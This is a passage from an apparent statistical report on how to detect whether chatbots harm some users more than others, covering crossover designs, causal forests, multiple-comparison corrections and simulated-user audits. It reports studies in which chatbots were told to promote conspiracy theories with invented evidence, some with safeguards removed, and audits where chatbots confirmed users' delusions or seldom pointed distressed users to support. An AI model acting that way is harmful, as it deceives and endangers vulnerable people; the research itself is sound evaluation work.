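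Several teams have applied this method to antidepressants, which reduce depression by an average of about 2 points more than placebo on a 52-point scale. Many psychiatrists believe that some patients benefit far more than this average. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) compared the standard deviations of outcomes with drugs and with placebo in 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of drug to placebo was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score. Maslej, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) also found no more variability with the drugs than with placebo in 91 trials, although responses to one class of drugs were 11% more variable than responses to another.

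Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, worked out what such a ratio can rule out. Their estimate from 169 trials was 1.00, with an upper limit of 1.02. The table shows how much the drug's effect could vary between patients if the ratio were 1.02. That amount depends on a correlation these trials cannot measure, between a patient's improvement with placebo and the drug's additional effect on that patient.

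| Correlation with placebo response | Standard deviation of the drug's effect (points) | Patients who gain more than 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 15.5 | 37% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |

The last column assumes that effects follow a normal curve. Volkmann et al. and Munkholm et al. both think a strong negative correlation is unlikely and favour the simpler explanation that the effect is nearly constant.

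The review *Understanding variability* (2024) recounts that an analysis of 17,202 people in trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia first found that outcomes varied less with the drugs than with placebo. The same researchers later reanalysed the data and found more variability with the drugs (McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues, *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, 2022). The first analysis had assumed that drug and placebo effects were positively correlated, but data on individual patients showed a negative correlation. This doesn't show that antidepressants work the same way, but it weakens the argument that they are "unlikely" to.

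Researchers also disputed which measure to use. Some teams divided each group's standard deviation by its mean score before comparing groups, and one concluded that antidepressant effects do vary. This adjustment is valid only if the spread of scores grows in proportion to their mean. Volkmann and colleagues found that the spread hardly grows with the mean, so the adjustment makes outcomes with the drug look less variable than they are.

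Unequal variances do not prove unequal effects either. In the earlier example of a judge whose scale has a floor, B affects all ordinary users equally, yet the standard deviation of their scores doubles from about 0.7 to 1.4.

The method also has little power to detect harm in small groups. If B harms 2% of users by 0.5σ, and those users would otherwise score like everyone else, the standard deviation rises by about 0.25%. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 2.6 million people. So an equal spread of scores is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for everyone.

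### Harms that carry over

A repeated crossover requires people to return to roughly their original state before the next period. Araujo and colleagues warn that if a treatment's effects are not reversible, switching between treatments is "likely to deceive".

Suppose model B persuades every user of the same conspiracy theory, the belief adds 10 points of harm, and nobody ever gives it up.

| Order of models | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | First B minus A | Second B minus A |
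|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, B, A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

B harms everyone by 10 points, but the four differences average 2.5. In the first round, half the participants also appear immune. Only the first period gives the right answer, and in that period the study is an ordinary trial with one model per person. Senn and Hildebrand, in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, describe carryover as an interaction between treatment and period, which parallels the interaction between treatment and patient. In this example, analysts who ignored the order would mistake carryover for an interaction between treatment and patient.

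The design suits outcomes that pass quickly, such as how long someone chats in an evening, how well they sleep that night or whether they accept a wrong answer to a factual question. Researchers can leave gaps between periods and ignore the first part of each period. In a trial of nicotine gum for ulcerative colitis, which Araujo and colleagues cite, seven patients had two fortnights with nicotine and two with placebo, and the researchers measured symptoms only late in each fortnight. In a chatbot trial, researchers would also have to clear any memories the product had stored about the person.

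No gap is long enough for a delusion or a lasting change of belief to wear off. Emotional dependence can distort results in the other direction, because someone who has come to rely on B may be miserable when they switch to A, making A look harmful because of what B did. Munkholm and colleagues describe similar obstacles in depression, where drugs take weeks to work and withdrawal can be prolonged, and *Response heterogeneity* (2018) expresses doubt that the effects of psychological therapies wear off. It would also be hard to justify ethically giving B again to someone who had developed delusions while using it.

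For lasting harms, evaluators can give each person one model and compare groups of people with different traits. They can choose the traits in advance or use machine learning to find them. They can also use simulated users, which can start again from the same state, unlike people.

### What counts as the treatment

A chatbot is a less uniform treatment than a pill because each user helps create the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to talk to a deliberately rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll opens with an insult and it escalates.

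Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish between several effects, two of which matter most here. A policy, π, is the rule by which a chatbot turns the conversation so far into its next message, including its instructions, its training and any randomness in its replies. The policy effect is the average difference in outcome between two such rules:

E[Y(π_B) − Y(π_A)].

The message effect compares two possible replies, a and a′, at the same point in a conversation with history H:

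E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)].

Throughout this report, the average effects of models A and B are policy effects, and a person-by-model interaction is a difference between people in the policy's effect. Randomly assigning the models is enough to estimate the average policy effect if the policies stay fixed and one user's conversations don't affect another's. Researchers don't need to make the conversations alike, because the different conversations B has with different people are part of B's effect.

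Randomly assigning models to users does not show which messages caused harm. Suppose 100 of B's 1,000 users are paranoid and score 50 for harm whatever B writes, while the other 900 score 10. B tells 80 of the paranoid users and 45 of the others that their suspicions are justified. Users who received that message average 35.6 and those who did not average 10.9, a gap of almost 25 points, even though the message had no effect. The gap arises because paranoid users voiced their suspicions, which made B more likely to send them the message.

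Adjusting for the transcript may not fix this, because a person's state of mind can affect the outcome in ways their words do not reveal. Long conversations are also nearly unique, so there are few similar ones to compare. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising the message itself. When a user first voices a suspicion, for example, the system could choose at random between gently questioning it and suggesting that the user talk to a friend. This would estimate how the effects of the two replies differ at that point, but not elsewhere in the conversation. If the replies also differed in warmth or length, the result would not show which difference mattered. Identical words can also mean different things in different conversations, since "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a friendly exchange and patronising after a hostile one.

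The policy must also stay the same during the study. Fresh and Shin warn that it may change if a company updates the system, or if the system learns from one user's conversations and treats the next user differently. A month-long trial of ChatGPT that spanned OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4o update would have tested more than one policy under the same name. In a repeated crossover, an update between rounds could change which people B harms. The two differences would then agree less, and a lasting vulnerability to the old version would look like noise. Researchers can prevent this by testing a fixed version, but most users may have moved on to another by the time the study is published.

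## Searching for affected groups that nobody named in advance

The 6,400-person trial could detect concentrated harm only because its evaluators knew which users were vulnerable. Evaluators often have only a suspicion that some users fare worse and a long questionnaire about each participant. They then have to search the traits recorded in the questionnaire for a group that model B harms more.

### How false alarms accumulate

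Suppose B affects everybody equally and evaluators run 100 independent tests at the 5% level. About five will come out significant, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the evaluators publish only those five, readers will think B has five vulnerable groups.

Family-wise corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. Holm's version applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/99 to the next smallest, and so on until one fails. False-discovery corrections allow some false alarms but limit their expected share of the reported findings. In the usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, evaluators sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m,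 where k is its position in the list. They report that result and every one before it.

If ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.041 and five values above 0.1, five are significant without a correction. Four remain significant under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, and one under Holm's. The looser correction suits a search when researchers will retest the findings, while a public claim that a product harms a particular group calls for the stricter one, which requires more data. With 100 tests, using Bonferroni's threshold multiplies the number of people needed for 80% power by about 2.4, so the 6,400-person trial would need about 15,200.

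Many traits are correlated, as loneliness and depression are, so the Bonferroni threshold is stricter than necessary. The Westfall–Young and Romano–Wolf methods resample the data to estimate how large the largest result would typically be by chance, given those correlations.

An audit of AI companions shows how much these corrections can remove. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress with an outside cause, and chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each platform was to give each type of reply in each state, and compared groups of users within each platform by psychological risk, attachment to the chatbot, gender, age and topic of conversation.

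This produced 735 comparisons, of which 518 had at least 20 relevant messages in both groups. If no groups differed, about 26 of the 518 would pass an uncorrected 5% significance test by chance. Twelve differences of more than 5 percentage points remained significant after the false-discovery correction, and five remained significant after the family-wise correction.

All five concern what people talked about, and some are unsurprising, such as Character.AI giving less advice in personal conversations than in conversations about coding. The result most relevant to vulnerability passed only the looser correction. When users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question if they had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. A 9-point difference between topics passed the strictest correction because its estimate was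 more precise. The fact that only five of 518 results passed is therefore weak evidence that users' traits don't matter.

The audit also doesn't test for a person-by-model interaction. Chu and colleagues made every comparison within a single platform, and they measured replies rather than harm. A comparison of the platforms' differences would be hard to interpret anyway, because the GPT-4.1 users took part in a controlled study while the others donated their own transcripts.

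The ranking of groups can also be mostly noise, as hospital data show. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two statistical models that predict deaths in intensive care, across 158 groups chosen in advance. The measure of accuracy was the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. One model was ahead by 0.049 overall. In nine groups, the gap was distinguishable from a minimum of 0.05, and therefore from the overall gap.

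Adu Bonsu ranked groups by an index that combined each group's gap with its death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over ranked highest, but there were only 581 of them, too few by the study's own standard. The groups defined by three traits at once were all too small as well. No group met the full rule for high priority, even before the Romano–Wolf correction. The ranking also had almost no correlation (0.032) with the size of the gaps in a separate part of the data. In simulated groups of 25 with no true gap, the procedure reported a gap 61% of the time, so its p-values would be wrong before any correction was applied.

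### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

Testing traits one at a time can miss a group defined by a combination, such as lonely people under 25 who sleep badly. A causal tree searches for such combinations, and a causal forest averages many trees. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, describe this procedure:

1. Draw a random subsample of the participants and divide it into two halves.
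2. In one half, try splitting people on each trait, for example at age 25. Estimate B's effect on each side of the split, and keep the split that best separates large effects from small ones.
3. Split the resulting groups in the same way until they are small. The final groups are called leaves.
4. Assign the people in the other half to these leaves, and use only their harm scores to estimate B's effect in each leaf.
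5. Repeat all this for many subsamples. To predict B's effect on a given person, find that person's leaf in every tree and average the estimates.

A common score for comparing splits is

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)² × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on the two sides and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. Suppose that among 1,000 people, B adds 10 points of harm for the 200 who are lonely and 1 point for the other 800. Splitting on loneliness scores 0.16 × 9² = 13. If B adds 4 points for the younger half and 1.6 for the older half, splitting on age scores only 0.25 × 2.4² = 1.4, so the tree splits on loneliness.

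The score favours even splits. A split that isolates 2% of people needs a difference in effect about 3.6 times as large to score as high as an even split. This protects against flukes in tiny groups but also makes a small vulnerable group harder to find.

Step 4 uses fresh data because the search in step 2 favours splits that look large by chance. If chance makes B look especially harmful to people under 25, the tree is more likely to split at that age, and the same data would then exaggerate the harm. Statisticians call using separate data "honest" estimation. Hou and Fernández-Loría point out in *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) that it also leaves less data for finding the right split. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to predict individual effects as accurately as forests that used the same data for both steps. The loss was greatest when effects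 varied a lot and the data were good enough to detect the variation. Evaluators who want to publish the size of the harm to a discovered group still need data that they didn't use to find the group.

Averaging over trees helps because a single tree can change a lot when the sample changes by a few participants. It also smooths the predictions, so a person aged 24 and one aged 26 no longer get very different estimates just because a tree split at 25. Each participant helps choose the splits in some trees and estimate the effects in others.

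Wager and Athey's confidence intervals use the variation between trees. For a person with traits x, the estimated variance is

V(x) = ((n − 1)/n) × (n/(n − s))² × Σᵢ Cov[τ̂_b(x), N_ib]².

n is the number of participants, s is the size of each subsample, τ̂_b(x) is the estimate from tree b, and N_ib is 1 if tree b's subsample included participant i and 0 otherwise. The variance is large if the estimates depend heavily on whether particular participants were included. A confidence interval based on this variance applies to one set of traits chosen in advance. If evaluators calculate intervals for 1,000 people and highlight the most alarming ones, they again face the problem of multiple comparisons.

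The theory behind these intervals assumes that every split leaves at least a fixed share of people on each side. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) shows that without this minimum, the standard search often splits off a handful of people, even when the treatment affects everyone equally, and the estimate for them is very noisy. Honest estimation doesn't prevent this. The error averaged over everyone can be small while the estimates for some people are badly wrong, and a larger trial may hardly reduce the worst errors.

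Requiring balanced splits makes rare groups harder to find. If each side must keep at least 10% of people, a tree can't isolate a group of 2% in one step. The first split would have to combine that group with at least four times as many other people, which dilutes the difference the algorithm needs to detect.

Meta-learners produce similar predictions using ordinary prediction methods. A T-learner predicts harm separately among users of A and users of B, then subtracts one prediction from the other, so errors in the two predictions can look like differences in effect. An S-learner makes one set of predictions with the assigned AI model as an input, and may give that input little or no weight if its effect is small. An X-learner uses the data from each group to fill in the missing outcomes of the other, then predicts the resulting differences. Researchers often build S-learners with Bayesian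 additive regression trees, which *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes as essentially a Bayesian version of random forests.

### Checking that the ranking is real

All these methods will rank people from least to most affected even if B affects everyone equally. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) offers a check that works with any of them. Evaluators train the method on part of the data, then test whether its predictions hold in the rest.

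Suppose 5,000 people take part in a trial and harm scores have a standard deviation of 20. The evaluators train a forest on half of them and use it to sort the other 2,500 into fifths by predicted effect. They then calculate B's measured effect in each fifth by comparing the members who used B with those who used A. (The numbers are invented.)

| Fifth, by predicted effect | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Measured effect in this fifth and all higher ones, minus the average |
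|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 13 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | |

Each measured effect has a standard error of about 1.8. The highest and lowest fifths differ by 7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12, so the forest has found a real difference. But its predictions are too extreme. It predicted an effect of 13 for the highest fifth, where the measured effect was 8.

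The best linear predictor test measures this exaggeration. It fits the line

expected effect = β₁ + β₂ × (prediction − average prediction).

Here β₁ is the average effect, and β₂ is the covariance of the true effects with the predictions, divided by the variance of the predictions. β₂ is 1 if the predictions are perfect, and 0 if they are pure noise or everyone has the same effect. In the table, β₂ is about 0.57, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the real differences between people are a little over half as large as the forest predicted.

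Evaluators can then describe the most affected group by comparing its average traits with those of the least affected group. They might find that 50% of the most affected fifth of users live alone, compared with 20% of the least affected fifth. This would help them decide whom to study next, but it wouldn't explain why those users fare worse.

A single division of the data could produce a strong result by chance, and evaluators might be tempted to try several and keep the best. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis with many random divisions, then taking the median p-value and doubling it, so a median of 0.02 becomes 0.04.

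The last column of the table shows how much worse B is for the top of the ranking than for the average participant. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to summarise this column in a single number. AUTOC is the plain average of the five values, which is 1.9. The Qini coefficient multiplies each value by the share of people it covers (0.2, 0.4 and so on) before averaging, which gives 0.64. The two numbers are on different scales, so 1.9 isn't stronger evidence than 0.64.

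AUTOC puts more weight than the Qini coefficient on the people at the top of the ranking. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, AUTOC worked better when the treatment affected about 10% of people or fewer, and the Qini coefficient worked better when effects varied across most of the population. Suppose B harms only 2% of users, by half a standard deviation, and a forest ranks all of them above everyone else. For 80% power, evaluators would need about 20,500 people in the test data with AUTOC and about 109,000 with the Qini coefficient. If they knew where in the ranking the vulnerable group ended, they would need 6,400, about a third as many as with AUTOC.

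The same test works for a ranking that involves no machine learning, such as a score on a loneliness questionnaire. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether five rankings, including two established heart-risk scores, could identify the patients who gained most from intensive blood pressure treatment. One large trial had found a clearer benefit than another, and earlier researchers had suggested that differences between patients might explain why. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained the rankings that needed training on one trial and tested them on the other. In the 9,069 patients of the SPRINT trial, none of the five rankings had an AUTOC distinguishable from zero (p-values from 0.13 to 0.59). This can mean that the treatment effect hardly varies or that the rankings are poor. The method did find clear differences in a large marketing trial.

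### Who a persuasive chatbot moves most

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) applied a causal forest to conversations with real people. In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

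| Chatbot | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 15.5 |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 in all of study 4 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.3 |
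| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41.4 |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39.4 |

The fourth study also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. When participants in the first study received a correction after being misled, their belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post. Hearing arguments against a theory made them much less willing to share posts promoting it, while arguments for it had little effect.

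Costello and colleagues fitted the forest to pooled data from the four studies, keeping only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. They found clear evidence that the effect varied across participants (p < 0.001). The estimated gap between arguing for and arguing against was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

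Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor. The gap was 5.4 points wider for each additional standard deviation of trust, and 4.2 points narrower with frequent use of AI. It also varied by theory, at 38.7 points for claims that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for claims about Area 51. Politics, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with the gap. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade (p = 0.042), but with at least ten traits in the analysis, that result wouldn't survive either kind of correction.

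None of the studies had a group that received no persuasion, so the forest could estimate only the gap between the effects of the two instructions. Suppose one person's belief in a theory would rise by 25 points if the chatbot argued for it and fall by 5 if the chatbot argued against it, while another person's would rise by 5 or fall by 25. Both have a gap of 30 points, but a misleading chatbot is much more dangerous to the first person. In the studies, women had a wider gap than men, but mainly because arguments against a theory moved them more. There was no clear sign that arguments for a theory also moved women more than men (p = 0.38).

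Costello and colleagues also analysed each side separately, using the change in each person's belief from before to after the conversation. This attributes the whole change to the chatbot. In earlier experiments, people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs on average, which supports that assumption for the average. But beliefs could still drift up in some kinds of people and down in others, which a comparison group would reveal.

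Some of the variation may come from the study and the chatbot rather than the participants. The forest's inputs included both, and the average gap ranged from about 16 points in study 3 to about 40 with Claude, Gemini and Grok. (The study 3 figure is somewhat higher among conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions.) This range is close to the one between the least and most movable quarters, so those quarters may differ largely in which chatbot people used. This is less of a concern for the figures for trust and AI use because the researchers standardised trust within each study.

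Dropping the conversations in which a chatbot didn't follow its instructions also weakens the random assignment. In study 3, the chatbot tried to persuade in 85% of conversations when told to promote a theory and in 99.5% when told to oppose it. If it refused to promote the most implausible theories, the people remaining in the two groups had different theories on average.

The forest's results are good evidence that chatbots can more easily influence people who trust AI more. They don't show whether one company's model is especially dangerous for those people. Study 4 randomly assigned participants to the four companies' models, so it could address that question, but each combination of model and instruction had only about 160 people.

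### Pulling small groups towards the average

Hierarchical models keep every group in the analysis but adjust the noisy estimates. They assume that the groups' true effects are spread around a common average, estimate how widely, and then combine each group's own result with that average:

adjusted effect = w × group's estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = T²/(T² + SE²).

T is the standard deviation of the true effects between groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose the average effect is 3 points and T is 3. In a group of 500 people, SE is about 1.8 and w is 0.74, so that group's own data determine most of the adjusted effect. In a group of 20, SE is about 8.9 and w is only 0.10. If B appears to add 20 points of harm in the small group, the adjusted effect is 4.7 points.

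This method can hide exactly the groups evaluators worry about. Suppose there are 100 groups of 20 people each. In 99 of them, the true effects are spread around 3 points, as the statistical model assumes, but in the last one B adds 20 points. The estimate for that group averages 4.7, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 10, which excludes the true effect of 20.

But leaving the estimates unadjusted doesn't solve the problem. In a set of 100 groups this small, noise alone typically produces at least one apparent effect above 20, even if every true effect is 3. The group that B harms ranks first only about a quarter of the time. Because the groups are all the same size, the adjustment doesn't change their order, so it doesn't make the harmed group harder to find, but it does make the harm look mild if evaluators find it. When groups differ in size, the adjustment also moves small ones down the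 list.

A simulation by Adu Bonsu gives a rough idea of how serious that problem can be. It compared a small group facing severe consequences with a large group facing trivial ones. An index that ignored statistical power ranked the small group first every time, while one that accounted for power did so 94% of the time. The simulation tested a penalty for low power, not a hierarchical model, but the danger to small groups is similar.

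The calculation with 100 groups goes wrong because it uses a distribution in which extreme effects are almost impossible. Evaluators can use a distribution that allows for a few outliers, so that a very large estimate shrinks less. They can also shrink the estimates for related groups towards those groups' own average. If B harms several groups of people with a history of psychosis, the estimate for a small group of this kind will then move towards their high average instead of the average for everyone. Both methods still need enough data to tell whether an outlier is real or due to chance.

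Collecting more data from the harmed group reduces the adjustment. With 2,000 people in the group, w rises to 0.92 and the adjusted effect to 18.6. Evaluators can therefore use the unadjusted estimates to decide which groups to recruit from next, and the adjusted ones to judge how much harm the current data support. If they already have reason to worry about a group, such as people with a history of psychosis, they can analyse it separately from the start, without adjusting its estimate towards that of people who don't share its risk.

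## Testing models with simulated users

When vulnerable people make up only 2% of users, evaluators need thousands of participants, or a very good questionnaire, to study them. Evaluators can instead simulate as many of these users as they want, and each one can talk to every chatbot without any harm carrying over from one conversation to the next.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They published enough detail about their framework, SIM-VAIL, for readers to compare the size of the interaction with that of the main effects.

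### How SIM-VAIL works

SIM-VAIL combines five vulnerabilities with six intents to make 30 user profiles. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment. The intents are what the user wants from the chatbot: confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky action, reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something, closeness, agreement that symptoms are minor, or admiration for an extreme state. Each profile had three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

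Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. In one profile, it played a person with psychosis who described coincidences in a way that invited the chatbot to find them meaningful, but never asked for confirmation. The model also had instructions to plan messages likely to draw out a safety failure, but not to ask for methods of self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when the simulated user decided the chatbot had failed, or after ten messages and replies.

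The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then read the whole conversation and scored the chatbot on 39 scales from 1 to 10. The main one is "concerning behavior", where 10 means clearly harmful. When GPT-5.2 rescored the conversations, the two judges' overall risk measures correlated at 0.91.

Agreement with human raters was weaker. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate 375 single exchanges without telling them which chatbot had replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, not Opus, judged single exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's rating and Sonnet's was 0.49, and the correlation between two doctors was 0.41. So Sonnet agreed with doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the doctors' own agreement was low. None of the ten doctors who stated a specialty was a psychiatrist. For whole conversations, which supply the main results, the only human rater was a psychiatrist who is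 an author of the paper. The psychiatrist's ratings agreed more closely with Opus's scores (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

As a control, the simulated user also played a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents. The chatbots' scores were significantly lower in these conversations, but the healthy users brought milder problems. The manic user considered large bets or working without sleep, while the healthy one considered quitting a job or overspending. The control therefore shows that chatbots behave better in ordinary conversations, but not whether they would treat a healthy person and a vulnerable person differently if both wrote about the same thing.

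### How large the interaction is

An F statistic compares the differences between group means with the differences expected from noise alone, so a value near 1 suggests no effect. Weilnhammer and colleagues report F(32, 540) = 4.65 for the interaction between vulnerability and chatbot, which chance is very unlikely to produce (p < 0.001). The F values for the main effects are 102.4 for chatbot and 105.72 for vulnerability.

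Each F value is an average over a different number of independent comparisons, called degrees of freedom, so the values can't be compared directly. Nine chatbots give 8 degrees of freedom, five vulnerabilities give 4, and their interaction gives 8 × 4 = 32. Multiplying each F value by its degrees of freedom gives the total variation from that source, in units of noise. These totals can be added together because every combination in the grid has the same number of conversations.

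| Source of variation in scores | F | Degrees of freedom | F × degrees of freedom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 102.40 | 8 | 819 | 30% |
| Vulnerability | 105.72 | 4 | 423 | 15% |
| Intent | 26.68 | 5 | 133 | 5% |
| Vulnerability × intent | 17.42 | 20 | 348 | 13% |
| **Vulnerability × chatbot** | **4.65** | **32** | **149** | **5%** |
| Intent × chatbot | 2.31 | 40 | 92 | 3% |
| Vulnerability × intent × chatbot | 1.60 | 160 | 256 | 9% |
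| Repeats of the same combination | 1 | 540 | 540 | 20% |

The choice of chatbot accounts for more than five times as much variation as its interaction with vulnerability, so each chatbot's average captures most of the differences this test finds between chatbots. Vulnerability is only part of a profile, though, and the three rows in which the chatbot interacts with vulnerability, intent or both add up to 18% of the variation. Noise inflates that figure, since 232 degrees of freedom would contribute about 232 units even if there were no interaction. Subtracting those units leaves about 10%, a third of the chatbot's share.

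The shares also depend on which chatbots and users are in the grid. Leaving out the best and worst chatbots would shrink the share in the first row, and adding healthy users would change the share in every row that involves vulnerability.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe with every profile and averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 70B were concerning with most profiles. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the two Gemini 2.5 models depended more on the user. These descriptions are rough, since in an analysis that combined all 13 mental-health scales, the Grok models were close to the other chatbots for users with OCD but much worse for users with mania.

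Part of the interaction may be a floor effect, because if a chatbot always scores about 1, the lowest score, its scores can't differ much between users. The published ordinal checks support the three-way interaction but do not test the vulnerability × chatbot interaction separately.

All nine chatbots date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. Within the tested families, newer versions generally scored better than older ones, except for Grok. The ranking is therefore out of date, and the pattern of interaction may be too.

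### New runs are not new people

The 540 degrees of freedom for noise come from the repeats. The grid has 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of profile and chatbot, each with three conversations. Estimating each combination's mean from its three scores uses one degree of freedom and leaves two, so the total is 270 × 2 = 540.

The F test therefore compares the interaction with the variation between repeats of the same instructions. The result means the pattern would probably recur if someone ran these 30 profiles again. It provides no evidence about other people with psychosis, because the grid contains only six descriptions of psychosis, all developed by the same three psychiatrists. All six feature suspicion or finding special meaning in events, and none centres on disorganised speech, for example.

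The published figures allow a slightly stricter test of the vulnerability × chatbot interaction. If the six intents were a random sample of what people want from chatbots, the interaction should be compared with the three-way interaction, which measures how much the pattern changes from one intent to another. That gives F(32, 160) = 4.65/1.60 = 2.9, which is still significant at p < 0.001. The vulnerability × chatbot interaction is therefore not confined to one or two intents, but this test still uses only one team's idea of each vulnerability.

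To generalise further, evaluators need many profiles for each vulnerability, and they need to treat those profiles as a random sample. Suppose they want to know how much worse chatbot B is than chatbot A for users with psychosis. They write P profiles and run each one m times with each chatbot. Let s be the standard deviation of the true B-minus-A gap between profiles, and e the standard deviation between repeats. The standard error of the average gap is then

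√[(s² + 2e²/m)/P].

More repeats reduce only the second term inside the brackets. The table assumes that s is 2 points and e is 1.5. Each row uses the same 180 conversations, 90 with each chatbot.

| Profiles | Repeats per profile with each chatbot | Standard error for these exact profiles | Standard error for such profiles in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
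| 30 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

An analysis that treats the profiles as fixed, as SIM-VAIL's does, would give 0.22 in every row. Only the last design has 80% power to detect a true average gap of 1 point across such profiles in general.

Using many profiles also lets evaluators estimate s. If the average gap is 1 point and s is 2, B would be the less concerning chatbot for about 31% of psychosis profiles, even though it is worse on average. Evaluators can't detect this reversal by testing only one profile.

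The source of the profiles matters as much as their number. Ninety profiles written by one language model reflect how that model portrays psychosis. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) started from 516 published psychotherapy cases and used GPT-5 to expand each into six patient profiles. Published cases are probably more unusual than typical ones, but they describe real patients. The six profiles from each case are related, so an analysis should treat the cases, not the profiles, as the sample.

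### Giving the same person a delusion

The same simulated person without the vulnerability is a better control than a healthy user with milder problems. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Lost in Delusion* to test six chatbots with 30 personas. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the personas from features of 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. Each persona had two versions, and in both the user grew more distressed over 16 turns until they expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming someone else. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as having a messianic mission.

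Fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion, compared with 41% from Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% from three smaller open models. In the version without a delusion, the rate was below 6% for every chatbot. The measure guarantees part of this apparently large interaction between user and model, because a chatbot can hardly confirm a delusion that the user never mentions, and the researchers counted "not applicable" as zero.

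Another measure, whether the chatbot directed the user to professional or social support, can be used for conversations with or without a delusion. Once users had expressed thoughts of harm, OLMo-3-7B did this at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figure fell from 37% to 11%. By contrast, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B did so more often when the user was deluded. This reversal between models is stronger evidence of an interaction between user and model than the confirmation rates are.

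Aquilina and colleagues only partly treated personas as a random sample, an approach the previous calculation supports. Their main statistical model allows for some personas drawing worse replies from every chatbot, but not for the gap between chatbots varying from persona to persona. It also has no term for the interaction between chatbot and delusion, so the evidence for that interaction comes from comparing the chatbots' percentages. The differences are large, but their uncertainty for new personas is unknown.

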